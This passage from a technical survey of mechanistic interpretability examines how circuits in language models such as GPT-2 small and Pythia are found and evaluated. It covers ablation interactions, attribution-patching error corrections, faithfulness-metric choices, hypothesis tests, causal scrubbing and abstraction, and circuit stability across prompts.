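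Groups of components can also interact in ways that individual scores cannot reveal. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit heads are ablated, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

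Redundancy also appears in the greater-than task. In GPT-2 small, ablating MLP block 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the two separate drops combined. Hanna and colleagues did not ablate combinations of components, so they could not have seen this.

### The dilemma for choosing prompts

Researchers could reduce interaction by choosing contrast prompts very close to the clean ones, but they would then miss components that matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of introducing three new ones, noising and denoising nearly agreed. But all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 for noising, including head 5.5, which had ranked second with three new names. This is probably because these heads pass on the position of the repeated name, which the swap leaves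 unchanged, so their interaction and patching scores are both small.

A low interaction score can mean either that a component works independently or that the contrast barely affected it. A contrast with three new names does show an effect from the induction heads, but almost all of it comes from their interaction with other components. Their measured effects therefore depend on the state of the rest of the model and may not hold when that state changes.

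Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. This takes little compute for single components, because they all share the same clean and contrast runs and each needs only two patched runs, one for noising and one for denoising. Measuring interaction between groups is much harder, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The IOI circuit was an unusually favourable case, because Wang and colleagues had already sorted its heads into groups with distinct functions. An interaction score would be much harder to interpret without such groups.

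### Whether tracing a single run avoids self-repair

Methods that trace information flow don't trigger self-repair, because they don't remove anything. This is an advantage when finding out which components carried the answer in a particular run. For example, head 9.9 writes strongly in favour of "Mary" on the clean prompt, and measuring its direct contribution can show this however well other heads would compensate if it were removed.

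Measuring a component's contribution can't show whether the component is replaceable. In the clean run, an OR gate and an AND gate with inputs A and B look identical, because A, B and the output are all 1. A method that uses only these values must give A the same score in both cases, although removing A leaves the OR gate's output at 1 and changes the AND gate's output to 0.

Inactive backups are an even harder case. Suppose A outputs 1, component D outputs 1 minus A's output, and component N always outputs 0. D and N both output 0 in this run, but if A fails, only D takes its place. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Their result therefore applies to single-component patching and attribution patching as well as to tracing.

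Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, first removes a known set of components, then looks for others whose ablation effects have grown. With the three name movers removed, it ranked the eight documented backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the high score depends on removing the name movers specifically. The method agrees better with Wang and colleagues' labels than Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results would suggest, perhaps because Gong and colleagues measured changes in the whole output distribution and not only in the logit difference. Beyond the documented backups, the method's scores agreed only weakly with independent measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.123).

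Mueller compares information flow routes to a philosophical theory in which a cause passes a conserved quantity to its effect. But he points out that similarity between vectors doesn't guarantee a faithful causal subgraph.

### Errors in gradient estimates

Attribution patching adds a separate source of error because it estimates the effect of a full swap from the gradient at one point. In the example where later layers compute 10z + z², the gradient in the clean run is 20, so the estimated effect of removing M's contribution of 2 is 40, but the true noising score is 36. In the contrast run, the gradient is 10, so the estimate is 20, but the true denoising score is 24.

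Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of this error comes from curvature in the rest of the network, not from the component's own activation function. Their correction adds a second-order term:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's output, and H is the curvature of the answer's score with respect to that output. In the example, the correction gives exactly 36 for noising and 24 for denoising. It removes the error introduced by the gradient, but the two scores still differ by 12 because of the interaction, and no better estimate of either score can remove that difference.

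In real models the later computation isn't a simple quadratic, so Zhang and Wang also divide the swap into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true scores.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
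| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The correction works well on IOI in two of the models, but a single step makes the estimates worse in Pythia-410M, and the estimates for factual recall hardly improve. Errors in attribution patching can change which heads a researcher selects. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked seventh by true patching on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

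Zhang and Wang use the size of the second-order term relative to the original estimate as a warning score. In Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which components to recheck than for deciding which estimates are wrong.

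Edin and colleagues address redundancy inside attention that makes gradients vanish. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to each of two positions, and both hold the value 1. If the attention score for one position falls, the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, shifts weight to the other position, and the output stays at 1. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, although lowering both scores together would change the output.

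Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) calculates gradients as if attention were more evenly spread, to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores at once. It also treats the normalisation scale as constant and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two signals. GIM outperformed earlier methods on MIB's circuit track, but Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when they compared both methods with the effects of patching one component at a time. GIM estimates the effect of changing several components together, and an accurate estimate of that effect should differ from the single-component effects when components are redundant.

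## What a faithfulness test shows about a circuit

Faithfulness tests avoid the problem of scoring components one at a time. Hanna and colleagues describe faithfulness as what justifies studying a circuit instead of the whole model. The argument that a faithful circuit explains a behaviour has four steps:

1. When researchers ablate the rest of the model, the behaviour remains, so the circuit can produce it alone.
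2. An arbitrary part of the model couldn't do this, so the result is evidence about these components in particular.
3. The full model therefore produces the behaviour with the same components, working in the same way.
4. A description of what those components do therefore explains the behaviour.

A high faithfulness score directly supports only the first step, and even that depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

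### Six choices in an ablation test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices researchers make when they test a circuit. They compared seven published studies, and no two had made all the same choices. The table shows the options for each choice and the ones selected for two familiar scores.

| Choice | Options | IOI | Greater-than |
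|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Layers, heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| What to ablate | Whole outputs, single edges or full paths | Whole outputs | Full paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average or a contrast value | Average | Contrast value |
| Token positions | All, or only some | Some | All |
| Direction | Damage the clean run or repair the contrast run | Damage | Damage |
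| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

Damaging everything outside the circuit and repairing only the circuit are different tests, although a good circuit should give the right answer in both. When researchers repair a circuit inside a contrast run, clean information can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Damaging those edges in a clean run prevents this.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%.

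| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Rises well above 100%, to nearly 150% on average |
| Use contrast values instead of averages | Falls, though not significantly for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Falls |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Rises steadily |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than for prompts that name the recipient first |
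| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises substantially |

The same circuit could score below 0% or above 100%, depending on the combination. Ablating heads and ablating edges give different results because ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact. For example, the previous token heads could still send output directly to the name movers, although the published circuit has no such edge. The 87% is therefore the score of a graph with more edges than the one Wang and colleagues published.

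A faithfulness score can depend on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Scores varied enormously between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this high when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the full model favors "Mary" by a logit difference of only 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 2 scores 20,000%. But a few extreme prompts can't explain all the variation, because even the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not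 on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

They found similar problems with two other circuits. One completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model. Its score dropped sharply when they kept the circuit only at the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that computation at other positions also contributes. The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they used contrast values instead of averages, while guessing would give 33%. The contrast prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablated components were pushing the model toward a wrong answer. The researchers who found this circuit had only wanted to find where recall happens, so the result doesn't refute their claim.

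### How ablation sets the task

Miller and colleagues argue that researchers must choose both a set of prompts and an ablation to define a task. Their example is a tiny Tracr model that computes, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge in the model carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation of this edge destroys information that the model needs, so the edge belongs in the circuit. If the edge's value is instead replaced with its value from a contrast prompt, the position stays the same and the edge can be left out.

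The researchers who introduced ACDC used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing methods that searched with contrast values. None of the three methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the contrast-value circuit as the correct answer and made every method score edges, all three recovered it perfectly. Researchers face the same choice of ablation for IOI. They can use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, or averages over similar prompts if they take that decision for granted. Averages over ordinary web text would also remove most of the information that a name should come next.

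This argument justifies only some of the variation. The number of prompts used to compute an average and the order of averaging have nothing to do with the task. The unit of ablation should also match the claim. Miller and colleagues say researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and should test a circuit that specifies token positions by ablating at those positions. Under the test that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, the median IOI score is well over 100%, so the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

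### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers also judge a new circuit by how many components it shares with one found by hand. Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can share most of those components and still have low faithfulness. For each task, they took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components. Its faithfulness was 51% for greater-than and 0% for IOI.

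A single missing edge can make a circuit fail. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of GPT-2 small's behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more components with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but EAP-IG's circuit was much more faithful. EAP had missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which many later components depend on. The IOI comparison has another weakness, because a new circuit could contain all 26 heads found by hand and still lack MLP blocks that the task needs.

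Hanna and colleagues also tested circuits on tasks other than the ones they were found for. One circuit completes phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category, and another names the country that a capital belongs to. The two had a component overlap of 0.58, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between overlap and faithfulness was 0.87, but they could infer little about any particular pair from moderate overlap.

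### Testing circuits against chance

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed five statistical tests to address this. Each test checks a null hypothesis, or starting assumption, against the data. Some of the null hypotheses describe an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes those tests when the null hypothesis is not rejected.

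| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The chance that the circuit outscores the full model on a random prompt is between 40% and 60% | Doesn't reject it |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score | Doesn't reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge, more than 90% of the time | Doesn't reject it for any edge |
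| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejects it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejects it |

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges. Shi and colleagues obtained them by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges. They corrected for testing many edges at once, because otherwise some would fail by chance.

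Researchers applied the three tests of an ideal circuit to two Tracr models and to four circuits previously found in trained models. The four include the induction circuit, which continues repeated text and comes from a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence (prompts on which it beat the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
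|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues report that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test in their main results but fails it in an appendix, where fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

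The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between the circuit and the model. A circuit that always fell short of the model by 0.01 would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing is also limited evidence, since a test can fail to reject a false hypothesis when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens for the equivalence and independence tests.

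The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. This is good evidence that the published circuits aren't arbitrary parts of the model. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed this test when the random circuit could be drawn from anywhere in the model.

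Removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when activations were replaced with contrast values. This can happen because components outside a circuit may push towards the wrong answer once the circuit is gone, as the earlier results on group ablations show. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

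They also removed edges from the published circuits, starting with the least important. Removing about half of the greater-than edges and a fifth of the IOI edges had little effect on faithfulness. A published circuit can therefore be much better than chance and still contain many edges that barely affect its faithfulness score.

### Whether a search can manufacture a circuit

Outperforming random circuits is weaker evidence for a circuit when an algorithm found it by searching for the highest score. There are an enormous number of possible subsets of a model, and some may give the right answers through a computation that the full model doesn't use. Researchers have found subnetworks that perform vision tasks well inside networks with random weights.

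A 2026 study of weight-sparse language models shows this happening with circuits that looked easy to interpret. Nearly all the weights in these models are zero, which should leave fewer connections to explain. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimising both the number of nodes and the error on a narrow task. The study confirmed that weight-sparse models usually give smaller circuits than ordinary models, then tested for signs that the circuits misrepresented the model.

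One task was to follow a clause about a man or woman with "he" or "she", and a circuit of around 10 nodes was enough. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed fewer nodes, so a circuit's size is some evidence of whether the model performs the task, but a small and accurate circuit doesn't prove that it does.

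The circuit for the real task also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last word back to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still gave the right answer because the remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. It scored as faithful even though it left out the step the full model uses to find the name.

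A further experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the answer is "him". The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could get the right answer either from the first person's gender, as intended, or by taking the opposite of the second person's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right answer 81% of the time. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 circuits with low error. Many of them gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, so they must have relied on a rule that the model wasn't mainly using.

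Two features of the procedure help explain these failures. After pruning, the final normalisation amplifies what is left, so a few weak signals can determine the answer. A search can also remove important components whose effects cancel out. The researcher chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later suspected that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones.

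Several controls would catch such circuits:

- Run the same search on a task with arbitrary answers and on a model with random weights. If it does as well there, its success on the real task is not evidence of a mechanism.
- Test the circuit on prompts where rival explanations predict different answers, and compare it with the full model instead of the answer key.
- Compare activations and attention patterns inside the isolated circuit with those in an ordinary run.
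- Keep the normalisation scale at its ordinary value. In the study this made circuits larger, though it improved their answers on same-gender prompts in only one of two models.
- Ablate many different subsets of the remaining components, including subsets chosen to do damage. If the right answer depends on errors cancelling, partial ablations should upset the balance.

The risk of exploiting the test is greatest for methods that directly train a circuit to score well on it. EAP and similar methods score edges before building a circuit, so they have fewer chances to exploit the test, but omitting components can still raise their circuits' scores. Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG to find a category circuit that was more faithful than any from exact patching, and warned that it might be missing important heads that work against the right answer.

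### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary faithfulness test leaves the circuit's own values unchanged, so it can't show which information in those values matters. Causal scrubbing also tests a claim about what each component represents. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents it as an algorithm for scoring such claims. The central idea in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is that an explanation implies which activations can be swapped without changing the behaviour.

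Miller and colleagues give the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If that is all it does, then replacing its activation with one from another even input should leave the answer unchanged. For IOI, a researcher might claim that the S-inhibition heads carry only the order of the names. The test would go like this:

1. Take the sentence about Mary and John, and replace values outside the circuit with values from random prompts.
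2. Replace the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence about Alice and Bob that has the same order.
3. Check whether the model still favours "Mary" as strongly.

If these heads also need to pass on the name "John", the score should fall. An ordinary faithfulness test wouldn't detect this, because the heads would keep their clean outputs from the original sentence.

A vague explanation can pass a faithfulness test. If a researcher claims that a head carries everything about the prompt, no other prompt matches closely enough to swap in, so the head keeps its original value. A pass is therefore informative only to the extent that the explanation allows swaps that could have hurt the model's performance.

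The full method also takes a lot of compute because it treats every route from input to output separately. Each attention layer or MLP block doubles the number of routes, so GPT-2 small has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, even before heads or token positions are counted separately. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments and described them as often intractable.

### Causal abstraction

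Causal abstraction compares the model with a complete algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for finding algorithms that faithfully simplify a model. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm with part of the model, change both in the same way, and check whether the algorithm and the model still agree. The change is called an interchange intervention because it gives a variable the value it would have on another input.

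One simple algorithm for IOI has a variable for whether the giver is named first or second. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the giver is named second, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". Suppose a researcher replaces the variable's value with the one from a sentence where Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives. The giver is named first in that sentence, so the algorithm now outputs the second of the original names, "John". If the network represents this variable in the proposed place, swapping in the activations there from the Alice sentence should make the network output "John" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

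This is more demanding than preserving the right answer, since the network has to produce a particular new answer. It also requires researchers to have the right hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers can miss a structure that is there if they test the wrong matches between variables and activations. DAS, the gradient-based search for directions described earlier, reduces this problem by learning the match. But learning the match also gives researchers more freedom to find one that the network doesn't use.

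Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how serious this can become. A learned match uses an alignment map φ, which is a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations h into new variables. The researcher swaps some of those variables and applies the reverse function:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen variables swapped)

DAS normally restricts φ to a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can then recover the exact inputs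 behind the swapped variables, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The map does the computation, so the match reveals nothing about how the network does it.

Their experiments dropped the assumption that the network can do the task. With a non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on IOI in Pythia models with random weights. With linear maps, accuracy approached 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during training this accuracy followed the model's ability much more closely. Linear maps still sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so requiring linearity is not a complete safeguard.

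The objection is limited because the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from limited examples will work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low. Testing on unseen names and on a random-weight model should therefore expose many empty matches. However, no general rule determines how complicated a map researchers should allow, and Sutter and colleagues leave that choice to be made case by case.

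### Circuits with provable guarantees

All these tests sample a limited number of inputs and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead search for circuits that provably stay close to the model across a continuous range. They guarantee two properties:

- Input robustness, which means that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance δ of the model's output for every input in a small region around the test inputs.
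- Patching robustness, which means that the circuit's output on the test inputs stays within δ for every set of ablation values that inputs in a given region could produce.

To prove either property, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use verification software to bound how much the two outputs can differ. Patching robustness directly addresses the sensitivity to ablation values that Miller and colleagues found, at least within the chosen region.

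They tested this on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling were robust throughout the input region, compared with 100% of the certified circuits. The certified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters against 16.5, but took about 2,971 seconds to find, compared with 0.23 seconds for sampling. For patching robustness, 46.4% of circuits found with zero ablation passed, as did 33.3% of those found with mean ablation. Certifying that property took about 5,400 seconds per circuit.

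Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. They illustrate these with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x and y, and six components that output y, x, x, x⊕y, x⊕y and 0. Here x⊕y is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise. Combining all six outputs with ⊕ gives y.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | A faithful circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
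| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | y, x, x |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group breaks it | x, x⊕y |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | y |

The circuit y, x, x fails if you remove either copy of x alone, but still works if you remove both. A test that removes one edge at a time, such as the minimality test of Shi and colleagues, can't rule out this kind of redundancy.

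A simple search that removes components one by one is certain to reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The IOI circuit lacks this property under ordinary tests, since its faithfulness goes up and down as researchers remove edges. Hadad and colleagues prove that combining their two guarantees ensures the property, provided the patching region contains the input region and combinations of reachable activations are also reachable. A real model's residual stream may not meet the last condition, as the earlier examples of unnatural patched states show.

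These guarantees are not yet available for large language models, because verification software can't handle networks of that size. Text also poses a problem that images don't, because most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. Much of the work of verifying all of them could therefore go to inputs that never occur. Even a perfect guarantee would show only that the circuit's outputs match the model's over the chosen region, not what the circuit's components compute.

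### From "this head matters" to "this head copies names"

Path patching was developed from causal scrubbing. Miller and colleagues explain that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues dropped the requirement to explain every node and asked only whether a path matters. This made circuits easier to test, but claims about what each node does needed separate experiments.

Suppose that ablating a name mover head lowers the logit of "Mary". The head might copy the name it attends to, copy any word it attends to, or raise the logits of names in general. All three would make the head matter on the Mary and John sentence, and all three would let it belong to a faithful circuit. They make different predictions elsewhere:

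| Experiment | Copies names | Copies any word | Raises names in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the head's output from a prompt where it attends to "Alice" | "Alice" rises | "Alice" rises | All names rise |
| Force the head to attend to "John" | "John" rises | "John" rises | All names rise |
| Force the head to attend to "store" | "store" doesn't rise | "store" rises | All names rise |

Wang and colleagues' simulation of perfect attention to a name is good evidence that a head copies the name it attends to, rather than favoring names in general. It doesn't by itself justify the word "names" in the label, because a head that copies everything would pass too. Justifying that word takes an experiment with other words, and researchers using IOI prompts have little reason to try one, since the answer is always a name.

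The label also needs evidence about what the head reads and what uses its output. A head could copy a name into the residual stream without affecting the answer, or affect the answer through a part of its output that has nothing to do with the name. To test this, a researcher could replace only the part of the output that promotes "Mary" with the corresponding part for "Alice". If copying explains the head's effect, this should shift most of that effect from "Mary" to "Alice". If the answer hardly changes, the head may still affect it in some other way.

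Researchers have to run these experiments in the full model, because isolating a circuit can change what its parts do. In one of the weight-sparse circuits, a node's value at the last word depended on the gender of the first name, and the node lowered the logit of "him" when that name was female. In the full model, the node's value there didn't depend on the first name. A researcher who labelled the node from its behaviour in the pruned circuit would have described a role it didn't have in the full model.

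## Whether circuits are stable, unique and specific to a task

A faithfulness score measures one circuit on one set of prompts. It can't establish that another search would find the same circuit, that no other circuit would do as well, or that the circuit is specific to the task rather than involved in everything the model does. Researchers usually speak of "the circuit" for a task, which implies all three.

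### Repeating the search

A circuit is stable if a search finds nearly the same one after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new sample of prompts. The usual measure is edge overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two circuits of 100 edges each have an overlap of 0.56 if they share 72 edges and 0.23 if they share 37.

One reason to expect circuits to be unstable is that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When EAP was used to estimate the effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so gradient estimates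 add noise to effects that already vary.

They then searched for circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. They changed the prompts in three ways and repeated the search after each change. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
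|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generate new prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling with replacement is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts, yet it changed the circuits much more than new prompts did, possibly because the tests differed in some other way. The paraphrasing row also isn't fully comparable with the others, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts.

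Changing the search settings could replace almost the whole circuit. Of seven configurations tested on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combined edge scores by taking the median instead of the sum, and used contrast values instead of averages. Its circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical of the seven, yet the two matched the model about equally well, with errors of 0.20 and 0.19.

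The instability of the IOI circuits in the same model is weak evidence about how stable a faithful circuit would be. Those circuits had sizes of only 3 to 12 and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts.

Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula, and a better formula reduces it. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the two prompts, but a component's activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a method called CEAP, which weights each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step:

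EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over the steps of (gradient in the step × change in activation during the step)

With invented numbers and two steps, the formulas can rank two components differently:

| Component | Change in each step | Gradient in each step | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, then 1 | 1, then 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
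| Q | 2, then 2 | 2.5, then 2.5 | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

If the gradients stay constant throughout each step, and P and Q contribute separately to the output, the true effects of P and Q are 8 and 10. CEAP ranks them correctly, but EAP-IG doesn't. The paper proves that CEAP's underlying score always gives the right order when the output is a sum of separate contributions. The researchers also compared circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts in four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness.

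### Different templates

Circuits found with CEAP still depend on the prompt's wording. The same researchers used it to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates of one task. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. One circuit encouraged plural verbs on one prompt but singular verbs when the researchers patched it on another.

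*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. It cites Méloux and colleagues for the observation that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically. But of the three changes Méloux and colleagues tested, paraphrasing gave the highest average overlap between circuits. Both sets of results can be right, because a circuit based on average scores over a whole dataset may stay much the same even if the circuits for individual prompts differ.

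Weight-sparse training doesn't clearly make circuits more specific to a task. In sparse models trained on code, circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks. The overlap may have increased only because each remaining part serves more functions.

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't show that the model computes the answer in two ways, because different edges might serve the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. They kept this pattern fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. In each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times per condition,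 on new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Repeating the search within a band therefore replaced about 44% of a circuit's edges, and searching in a different band replaced only slightly more. Yet each circuit was about as accurate on another sample from its band as on the sample used to find it.

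Makou and colleagues then asked whether the edges found in only one band do anything special for that band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one, and calculated:

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain in accuracy on its own condition

A transfer efficiency near 1 means that the added edges help every band, and one near 0 means that they help only their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01. The lowest transfer efficiency in any model was 0.81. Most of the added edges appeared in just one of the three searches.

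A test that could not detect differences would give the same result, so the researchers checked theirs on small transformers trained to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt sets whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule.

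Two other results in the study are less convincing. Swapping the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands made the model give the other prompt's answer, as it did within a band. But in Pythia-1.4B this worked best at layer 21 of 24, where the residual stream may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model computed it. Whole circuits also transferred unevenly between bands. In the same model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for common words being smaller.

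They found similarly high transfer on subject-verb agreement, the task on which CEAP had found two groups of templates. However, they varied how common the nouns were and kept the template the same, so their result doesn't show whether transfer stays high when the template changes.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task works on others. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax (active or passive), the complexity (two or three people in indirect object identification) or the domain (names or single letters). They tested each circuit on other variants of its task in up to three models. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

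| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
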